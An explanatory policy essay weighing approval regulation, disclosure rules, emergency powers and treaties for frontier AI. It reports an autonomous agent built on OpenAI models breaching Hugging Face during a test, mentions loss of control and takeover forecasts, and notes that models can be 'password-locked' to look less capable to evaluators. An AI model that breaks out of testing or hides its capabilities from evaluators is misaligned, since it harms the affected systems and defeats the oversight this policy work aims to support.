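# Regulating advanced AI as a product or as a security threat

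## What is being chosen between

Governments have two established ways of dealing with dangerous technology. They can regulate it as a product, as they do aircraft and medicines, by requiring the maker to meet standards, submit to tests and audits, and sometimes wait for permission to sell. Or they can treat it as a security threat, as they do weapons and the materials for them, using emergency orders, export controls and treaties. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has some features of both. Companies sell it to hundreds of millions of people as an everyday service, and some of the people who run those companies say a sufficiently capable version could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*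 (2026).

Both approaches are under discussion in Washington. AP reported on 4 December 2026 that the leading proposals before Congress include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models and compulsory incident reports. These are all product rules. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the country to treat AI development as a national emergency and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

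### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes, so its maker cannot list its uses in advance as a drug maker can. The models that qualify also change, and last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. Lawmakers need a fixed line, so they usually set a compute threshold and apply a rule to models trained with more than a certain number of operations (FLOP), typically 10^25 or 10^26. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by a Washington think tank, shows that US bills tend to set the threshold high, often alongside a cost or revenue test, while the EU sets it lower and lets officials add smaller models individually. A compute threshold is fairly easy to check, but the amount of compute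 used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that beats every mathematician but fails at ordinary planning does not meet this definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about the human level across a wide range of tasks. Researchers have no agreed threshold for either. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner calls present systems "spiky" because he thinks they are already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but still fall short in aspects of common sense.

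In the United States, "superintelligence" has had a second, official meaning since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, so it probably includes spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, but only Congress can change the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name* (2026). Under the order's definition, Sanders's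 ban would seem to outlaw spam filters. Below, "superintelligence" keeps its older meaning.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It doesn't require superintelligence, because a system of modest general ability could cause it if it were good enough at breaking into computers and copying itself onto them. CSIS found that most US frontier AI bills cover loss of control, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

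Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release. Rules that attach to a sale can fail to cover it, as a bill now before Congress illustrates. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The bill was prompted by an incident OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which an autonomous agent built on its models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As drafted, the bill would seem not to cover that incident, because it applies to systems that a company offers to third parties and to incidents that occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test,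 with a model OpenAI had not released.

### Product rules, emergency powers and treaties

New medicines are a familiar case of product regulation. The company has to persuade a regulator that the drug is safe and that it works, and the regulator may refuse because the evidence is weak, without proving that the drug is harmful. This is approval regulation, the strictest kind. Milder kinds let companies sell without prior approval. American car makers, for example, certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect.

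An emergency power lets an executive act at once, with fewer procedural checks than ordinary law requires. On 11 September 2001 the US aviation authority ordered civilian aircraft to land and closed the country's airspace, without having to show that any particular plane was dangerous. Commercial flights began to resume two days later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious example among treaties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and international inspectors account for their uranium and plutonium. The treaty therefore controls the materials years before anyone could build a bomb from them.

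| | Product regulation | Emergency power | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | A product, and through it the maker | Whatever the order names: a company, a product or an activity | An activity or a material in every member state |
| When control begins | Before sale under approval regulation; otherwise mostly once the product is on the market | When an official finds a threat | When the treaty takes effect, possibly long before the danger exists |
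| Who bears the burden of proof | The maker under approval regulation; otherwise mostly the regulator | In practice, whoever wants the order lifted | Each state must show that it complies; an accuser must then convince the other members |
| Who decides | A specialist agency, under review by courts | A president, minister or agency head | Governments jointly, with advice from inspectors |
| How a decision is reversed | New evidence, an appeal, a recall or withdrawal of approval | The executive lifts the order, it expires, or a court or legislature ends it | The members amend the treaty, or a state gives notice and leaves |

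The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, which is common with frontier models. Suppose evaluators have tested a new model for two months and cannot tell whether it is safe. Under approval regulation, it stays off the market. Under the milder product rules, it goes on sale because nobody has shown a defect. An official with emergency powers can allow or block it, and the outcome depends heavily on who holds the office at the time. A treaty that forbids the activity applies without any assessment of the individual model, which is useful if the whole class of systems is dangerous but wasteful if most of it is harmless.

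How easily mistakes can be reversed is harder to compare than it looks in the table. An executive can lift a mistaken emergency order in an afternoon, whereas a mistaken treaty may take years to amend, but both examples involve rules that were too strict. A regulator that wrongly approves a drug can withdraw it and stop the harm from growing, but withdrawing approval from an AI system achieves nothing once people have lost control of it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over how much weight to give that possibility.

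Real proposals do not always fit into one category. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act borrows from bank licensing and controls the company itself. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Export controls on advanced chips are a security instrument that one government can apply without a treaty or a declared emergency. Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium because they are a physical input that officials can try to count.

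### Three scenarios

How well each instrument works depends on how AI develops. Three scenarios cover most of the disagreement.

In the scenario of gradual progress with visible accidents, AI capabilities rise over a decade or more, with each new model resembling the one before. Accidents happen in public and are serious enough to get attention but small enough to recover from. Regulators investigate them and tighten the standards, which is roughly how commercial aviation became safe. The Hugging Face breach is the sort of accident this scenario relies on, since it became known and everyone could still respond.

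In a rapid advance inside one company, AI systems take over AI research, and better systems do the research faster, which produces still better systems. METR (2025), which measures what AI systems can do, gave a small group of forecasters a working definition in which AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027 and the rate of AI progress then more than triples. At three times the speed, a standard that takes a regulator a year to write would be behind by what used to be three years of progress. The whole process can run on systems deployed only inside the company, so an agency that watches only the market may see very little of it.

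A race between states begins when two governments, most plausibly those of the United States and China, each believe that the other could gain a decisive lead. Each then has a motive to shorten tests and keep accidents secret, and starts to see domestic safety rules as concessions to its rival. This attitude already exists to some degree. AP reports that Trump resists measures that might slow the industry partly because he considers it critical to global competition. A race could also cause a rapid advance inside a company, or result from one, so the scenarios can occur together.

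### How likely, and how soon

Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If it does arrive, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. On most accounts, superintelligence would come later than AGI.

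The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, arrives at much earlier dates by modelling how AI speeds up its own development. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) centres on the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. For the simplest version of the model, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers at the leading companies 2 times as fast today, that the part of that multiple above 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a multiple of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that would put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

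The result depends heavily on the first of those numbers, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's speed-up. Starting from that figure, the same calculation needs almost nine doublings, which moves the date to 2030. His co-author Brendan Halstead puts the probability at 60% by January 2030. These forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. An automated coder would still be some way short of superintelligence.

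Opinion among those who expect fast progress shifted again in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Part of the gap comes from definitions, since software engineering is one occupation and the panel defines AGI as mastering nearly all of them. The rest comes from disagreement about whether present methods are enough. The technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and 52.4% thought that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's summary, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. If they are right, extrapolating from coding speed will mislead. Yet 26.2% of the same small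 sample believed that AI capable of improving itself with little human help already exists.

The recent forecasting record counts somewhat against the late dates. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and that experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the institute had finished collecting answers. Underestimating the past 18 months of progress does not prove that the panel is wrong about 2050, but this record is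 a poor basis for a policy that works only if the panel is right.

There is less evidence about the scenarios themselves. An earlier round of the panel asked which description of AI progress would best fit the world in 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description and 28% the slow one, which leaves about half for something in between. None of these options corresponds exactly to an advance inside one company. A race between states depends on what two governments believe about each other, which forecasts of capability do not measure.

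### What governments use now

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments and tests, and on security instruments. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026, while export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Congress may tighten those controls after the Nvidia scandal described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several states have added product rules, mostly about disclosure. The EU regulates AI as a product but does not require prior approval for frontier models. According to CSIS's comparison, its rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. China comes closer to approval regulation because companies generally have to pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before they offer it to the public. Political content is among the Chinese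 regulator's main concerns. None of the three has joined a treaty that limits how capable an AI system may become.

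## Approval before release, on the model of drugs and aircraft

Approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the company that builds an AI model, because the company knows more about the model than anyone else. It chose the training data, watched the model's abilities grow over months, and can run tests before outsiders know the model exists. A regulator who had to prove the model dangerous would begin with almost none of this knowledge.

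American drug law took this form after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before inspectors had recovered the stock. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already remove harmful drugs from the market, and a law passed by Congress in 1938 let it block them before they went on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for frontier models, opens with this case because American AI companies, like drug companies in the 1930s, largely decide for themselves what to test.

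Incentives matter as well as information. A company that releases a dangerous model collects most of the profit, while the harm falls mainly on people who never bought it. Competition makes this worse, since a company that spends an extra three months on tests may lose the market to one that doesn't. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how approval counters these incentives. A regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the company tests more. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well, because they make more profit from their newest products than from their old ones and will soon need approval for another. Frontier developers, whose models go out of date within a year or so, would be in much the same position.

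In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he now wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block or reverse a model's release. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the risks were too unclear for anyone to write good tests into law, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead of binding rules. He thinks this has changed, and his main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious risks to cybersecurity.

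### How a drug or an aircraft wins approval

A drug company first tests a promising compound on animals to find out how toxic it is at different doses. It then needs permission to give the compound to people, and the FDA can take up to 30 days to review each trial plan. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people who have it, and can involve thousands of patients. The FDA follows the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits everything in one very large application, and a team of FDA experts has six to ten months to decide. Amodei estimates that the whole process typically takes seven to eight years, and when a drug works, people die because of the delay.

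After approval the FDA can order further trials, collect reports of side effects, inspect factories, change the label or withdraw the drug. This oversight works less well than the review before approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. The FDA had presumably lost much of its bargaining power once the drugs were on sale.

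An aircraft maker deals with the FAA from the design stage. Together they settle the "certification basis", a list of every requirement the design has to meet. Most of the requirements come from the federal code and are specific. A two-engined aeroplane, for instance, needs an available climb gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet upwards on take-off, and its emergency lights have to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them, including one for the stairways between its decks. The maker then plans tests for each requirement, carries them out on the ground and in the air, and argues from the results that the design complies. The FAA repeats a sample of the tests, with its own pilots flying. If the FAA is satisfied, the maker may produce and sell aircraft of that design, but the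 FAA can still ground them later, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024.

When *Certified Safe* appeared, only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington. But the FAA relies heavily on what manufacturers tell it. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the agency in 2014 to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX and covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of the aircraft later crashed abroad, killing 346 people.

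Drug and aviation regulators rely on different kinds of evidence. The FDA can approve a drug that nobody fully understands, because thousands of patients have taken it and statisticians can measure the results. The FAA cannot crash thousands of prototypes, but engineers understand fairly well why wings and engines fail. Regulators have neither a large sample of AI catastrophes nor a mature theory of how AI fails, so anyone who wants to approve frontier models has to say what would count as proof.

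### Anthropic's framework

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June and written mainly for the US federal government, sets out what one leading developer would accept. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects dangerous models may need less compute in future, in which case a capability threshold might make more sense.

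The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses these risks, name the officer responsible, and certify every year that it had complied. It would also publish a "system card" with the test results when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

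At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report on its models as a whole, including any substantially riskier ones that it used only internally. The report would estimate how much risk remained after the safeguards. Anthropic sets a high standard for the report, which should let an outsider follow most of the reasoning and reach much the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information.

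Serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), would be reported to the agency within 15 days. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would have counted. Loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the breach would have had to qualify under another category, such as significant damage.

Within six months of the law's passage, each company would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether the evaluator disagrees with the company's main conclusions. Companies will be tempted to hire the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random.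 It concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not exist yet.

Anthropic is less definite about what should happen when an evaluation goes badly. It wants some way to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models and offers lawmakers a range of options. In the version it describes most fully, the agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The company has not completed and published the system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations that the law requires.
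2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The company's own assessment or the independent one found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in spite of the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases require it to restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Congress could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders when the danger is imminent. It could also limit the agency to acting on the four violations, rather than on its own assessment of risk. Companies could challenge a remedy quickly, and the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic leaves lawmakers free to combine these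 elements and to begin with a lighter version.

This falls well short of what the FDA and the FAA do. No company would need a permit for a new model. The system card comes out when the model does, and the evaluator's published review covers the latest risk report, which may be several months old. A model could therefore be in wide use before any outsider had finished assessing it.

The burden of proof also differs. If evaluators with enough time and access still cannot tell whether a model is safe, none of the four violations has occurred and the model stays on sale. The FDA would reject a drug on evidence like that. It would also rely on its own judgement, which the AI agency could not do if Congress adopted the strictest of Anthropic's safeguards.

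Amodei's essay goes further than his company's proposal. He writes that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block those that do not meet high standards. Anthropic is more cautious, arguing that lawmakers can start with light rules and tighten them as capabilities advance and evaluators improve. This approach would suit gradual progress better than a rapid advance inside one company, when a report every six months could be too infrequent. Anthropic accepts that the reports may need to be more frequent if progress accelerates.

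### Approval that begins before training

*Certified Safe* comes much closer to the aviation model. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. A company would report to this agency before training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times Anthropic's figure, and would then apply for permission to train. In its application, the company would describe the model's design and data, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also predict how capable the model would be at various points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction.

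The regulator can check the predictions during training, because developers routinely save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. If the results fell outside the margins, the company would have to revise its forecasts and might have to strengthen its security. The regulator could pause training if, for example, the model already matched the best existing systems a third of the way through and was likely to improve much further. Companies would have a financial reason to forecast well, since overestimating capability would mean paying for unnecessary precautions and underestimating it would risk a pause.

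Meanwhile, the company and the regulator would draw up a certification basis and a test plan, as aircraft makers and their regulators do. After training, the company would run the tests. The regulator would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the tests without telling the company which ones, and perhaps add private tests. If the model passed, the company would receive a "model deployment card" stating how it could deploy the model. Any other deployment would be illegal. Capability tests, incident reports and inspections would continue while the model was in use.

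The approval process starts so early because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. A company can shelve a drug that fails its trials, but a thief can copy an unreleased model's weights and get the model without paying to train it. The company can also use an unreleased model for its own research. *Certified Safe* treats internal use as deployment that needs permission, so its scheme would in principle cover rapid advances inside one company, which rules about sales miss.

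Enforcing this would be difficult. *Certified Safe* classes secret internal deployment as a "deep" obstacle to approval, meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work on the problem. A company could give its engineers a copy of a model on the day its training ended. The main defence proposed is legal protection for employees who report it. Companies could also cheat on the tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, and regulators learned the truth from an employee who defied his supervisors. Researchers have shown that AI developers can similarly "password-lock" a model so that it appears less capable to anyone without the password.

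The certification basis is an even larger gap. *Certified Safe* asks for requirements that are demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but does not list them. The FAA can demand a climb gradient of 1.2% because engineers know how climbing relates to safety. Nobody can yet set a comparable figure for loss of control over AI. Filling the gap with whatever is easy to measure could be worse than leaving it open for a while. Amodei writes that Anthropic has met this problem several times with its own voluntary safety policy. Under a rigid list, 95% of the compliance effort can go to requirements of little value, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

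### How far AI resembles a drug

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI yet meets the conditions that make approval work. Drug regulators can identify the product and the company behind it. They know most of the harms to look for and have established ways to measure them. They can see whether tests are taking place and would probably notice if a company tried to develop and market a drug in secret. Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators would have difficulty doing each of these things for frontier AI.

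The product is hard to define. Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, but developers and their customers keep altering an AI model. They can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data) or add software that lets it use tools and try a problem many times. Either change can add abilities that the regulator never tested. Someone has to decide how much change makes a new model, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The firm that deploys the model may also not be the one that built it, and may have less expertise and less access to its workings. *Certified Safe* proposes making the company report changes to the regulator and repeat a sample of the tests. This works for changes the company makes itself but not for those its customers make.

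Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely a new drug is to cause it, but nobody can assign a probability to many of the harms that AI might do. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Other harms may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

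But this objection does not clearly favour release without approval. If nobody can estimate the danger, the company cannot show that its model is safe, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the company makes approval hard to obtain and, in the extreme case, amounts to a ban. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against that outcome, because someone can always imagine a catastrophe, and imagining one should not by itself justify the most restrictive response. Whether a ban would be a mistake depends on how seriously one takes the catastrophe, and the rules of evidence for drugs cannot settle that.

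The third difficulty is that the risks cross borders. Copies of a stolen model can run anywhere, and a model trained in a country with weak rules can harm people in a country with strict ones. Companies might also move their laboratories to wherever the rules are lightest. Common minimum standards would therefore matter more for AI than they do for drugs. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging, because Europe long had weaker approval standards than the United States but moved towards the stricter American standard.

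Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. The FDA's powers grew in stages, as pharmacology and statistics developed. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, the 1938 law added review before sale, and amendments in 1962 required proof of effectiveness. AI regulation could follow a similar course, with registration and reporting rules teaching officials what to look for while researchers work towards standard tests. It would help if training remained too expensive for all but a few companies and large training runs were easy to detect. On this view, Anthropic's framework would be a reasonable early stage.

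The plan's main weakness is that it would take a long time. Both the 1938 law and the 1962 amendments followed disasters, and the full system took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the most severe AI risks "may create conditions from which it is hard to escape" and may call for stricter rules from the outset. If superintelligence were a few years away, a regulator could not count on learning from several rounds of failure.

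### The debate between Tegmark and Ball

Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 podcast debate, shows that much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, opposes such a prohibition.

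Tegmark argued that product law ordinarily requires a maker to show that a product is safe before releasing it. He said companies that sell medicines, cars or aircraft must first satisfy independent experts, whereas the United States regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. This is true of medicines and aircraft, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and most consumer goods need no approval. Prior approval is normal for a narrower class of products, those that can kill many people and whose dangers buyers cannot judge, and that class would clearly include superintelligence.

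Tegmark cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, but wrongly said that it had affected more than 100,000 American babies. *Certified Safe* gives the number of US cases as 17. The true history supports prior approval better than his version does. Most of the harm happened abroad, and an important reason is that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the application to sell the drug in the United States.

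Ball first objected that a law against superintelligence would have to define it. He described a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up science and reasons about law better than any person. He expects something like it by about 2030, without the dangers Tegmark fears, and thinks a law with a plausible definition of superintelligence could ban it. Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and leave it to the company to show that its system would not cause them. This is a good answer, but as Ball pointed out, it describes a licensing system instead of a ban. Tegmark agreed that he had other industries' rules in mind.

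Ball then argued that regulators do not generally ask anyone to prove a negative. The FAA asks for positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that a regulator can set an overall limit and let companies find their own way to meet it. As an example, he said that builders of nuclear reactors have to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

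A regulator can set a single numerical risk limit for a complicated machine, but engineers calculate a reactor's risk from long experience of how its parts fail, and AI developers have no comparable basis for calculating the risk of losing control. For now, Tegmark's rule would therefore mean refusing to approve the most capable systems. He would accept that result because he thinks disaster is likely without such a regulator. Ball, who considers extinction very improbable, thinks it would sacrifice large benefits for little gain in safety.

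Ball also feared that a ban would create a monopoly. He said researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least parts of it, so under a ban some officially favoured group would end up building it alone. This is a stronger objection to a ban than to approval, because the scheme in *Certified Safe* would let any company that met the conditions train a model under supervision.

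Ball's political objection is harder to answer. AI threatens many established professions and industries, and he expects them to use any general AI regulator as a "cudgel" against technology that competes with them. A rule about catastrophe could become a rule that a model must not cause job losses. Anthropic's restriction to four risks would help prevent this, but a regulator with such a narrow mandate could struggle to respond to an unforeseen danger.

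Ball accepted that very unlikely but enormous harms are a classic reason for public policy to go beyond lawsuits, and said he might even support something like an FDA. Nathan Labenz, who introduced a rebroadcast in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, supports a prohibition and signed the institute's statement. He dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, partly because he thinks patients should be free to try medicines that might save their lives, but he would tolerate such a regulator if nothing better were available.

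### Whether approval would protect the largest companies

Ball worried about industries that feel threatened by AI. More commonly, people suspect that the leading AI companies want approval rules because their smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing, and Anthropic says it will put substantial money behind its own proposal.

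An application costs a small company a larger share of its budget than it costs a big one. Research on product approval, which *Certified Safe* cites, also suggests that companies with many products get quicker decisions and have to supply less evidence, even without regulatory capture. *Certified Safe* nevertheless classes the burden on small companies as a "shallow" problem. Its threshold applies only to the largest projects, and in 2024 the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train. A company that can afford such a model can probably afford the paperwork, and the government could subsidise those that cannot.

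A problem that *Certified Safe* itself classes as deep weakens this reply. Algorithms keep improving, so a developer needs less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, and compute keeps getting cheaper. *Certified Safe* puts the cost of matching a model trained at its threshold at more than $150 million in 2024 and only $1 million by 2028. A fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring in small companies, and the reply depends on their being exempt.

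Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending tests avoid this, because they would exempt small companies however far the cost of training fell. A company that mainly wanted to keep out start-ups would probably not have proposed them. But the tests would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from all the rules.

The charge is stronger where the rivals are large. Anthropic already has a voluntary safety policy, so a similar law would change its practice less than that of a competitor without one. Developers that publish their models' weights would be at a particular disadvantage. Once other people have copies of a model, its developer can no longer restrict access on an agency's orders, so a careful regulator would want more evidence before release. The danger may justify this, but it would also benefit companies that keep their weights private.

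A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is good. The more lasting concern is that a regulator used to overseeing a few firms might come to see a new competitor mainly as one more company to watch. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, because officials can then keep track of all of them.

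## Product rules without prior approval: disclosure, audits and liability

A government can regulate AI companies without deciding which models they may release. It can require them to publish what they know about a model's dangers and to hire auditors to check that they follow their own safety plans. It can also leave courts to award damages if a model causes harm. The company decides when to release a model and is responsible for the results. The frontier AI laws passed by American states work this way, and so, for the most part, do the EU's rules.

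### The case against a gate

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. The White House soon softened this position, but critics of prior approval responded to the idea by setting out their case in full.

Officials who approve models have to know what a safe one looks like. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration had no timetable for a standard that would satisfy it, and that one published the next day might be irrelevant by September. Officials who can't judge a model will tend either to trust the company or to refuse anything unfamiliar, and neither makes the public much safer. They need less expertise under disclosure rules, because researchers, journalists and competitors can look for mistakes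 in what a company publishes. Brookings describes California's law as an attempt to start with transparency and gather the evidence that later regulation would need.

Officials could also abuse the power to approve models. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could have held up every commercial release of the company's models. Anthropic could withstand a dispute with one large customer, but it could hardly have opposed an agency that licensed all its products.

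The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Officials who depend on a few companies for their expertise, and perhaps for their next jobs, are likely to see things as those companies do. Capture is a problem for milder rules too. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) points out that a leading company already does everything OpenAI wants the law to require. Fortune (2026) quotes similar suspicions about OpenAI's support for California's law. But capture does more damage when products need the agency's approval, because the agency can then keep a rival off the market, while a captured disclosure regime mostly produces useless paperwork.

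### Beta blockers and the cost of delay

Drug regulators have a reason to be too slow. They can expect a scandal if they approve a harmful drug but little blame if they delay a good one, because the patients who die during the delay never learn that the drug would have saved them. Critics of prior approval expect AI regulators to behave in the same way.

Their favourite example is propranolol, an early beta blocker (a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure). According to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The newsletter says this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

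The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1982, suggests that "thousands" is a reasonable estimate of the deaths that result from going without propranolol. Doctors gave 3,837 heart attack survivors either the drug or a placebo. Over an average of 25 months, 9.8% of the placebo group died, compared with 7.2% of those on propranolol, a difference of 26 deaths per 1,000 patients. At that rate, if 200,000 survivors a year had started treatment, about 5,200 fewer of each year's patients would have died over the next two years.

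The figure is a less reasonable estimate of the harm the FDA caused. The trial ended in 1981, after the delays the newsletter describes, and until then doctors had much weaker evidence that beta blockers saved heart attack survivors. American doctors could also prescribe propranolol for unapproved uses once it was on sale. Practolol, another beta blocker, supports the case for prior approval. The FDA had never approved it, but British doctors prescribed it in the early 1970s, until it turned out to damage some patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen.

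Delaying AI models would also do some harm, perhaps more than delaying drugs does, since one model can help with diagnosis, software and research at the same time. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive. But a patient waiting for a new drug may have no alternative, whereas someone waiting for a new model can keep using the old one. A three-month review deprives users of the new model's advantages over the old one for three months. That loss may be small when progress is slow, and very large if the new model can cure diseases that the old one can't.

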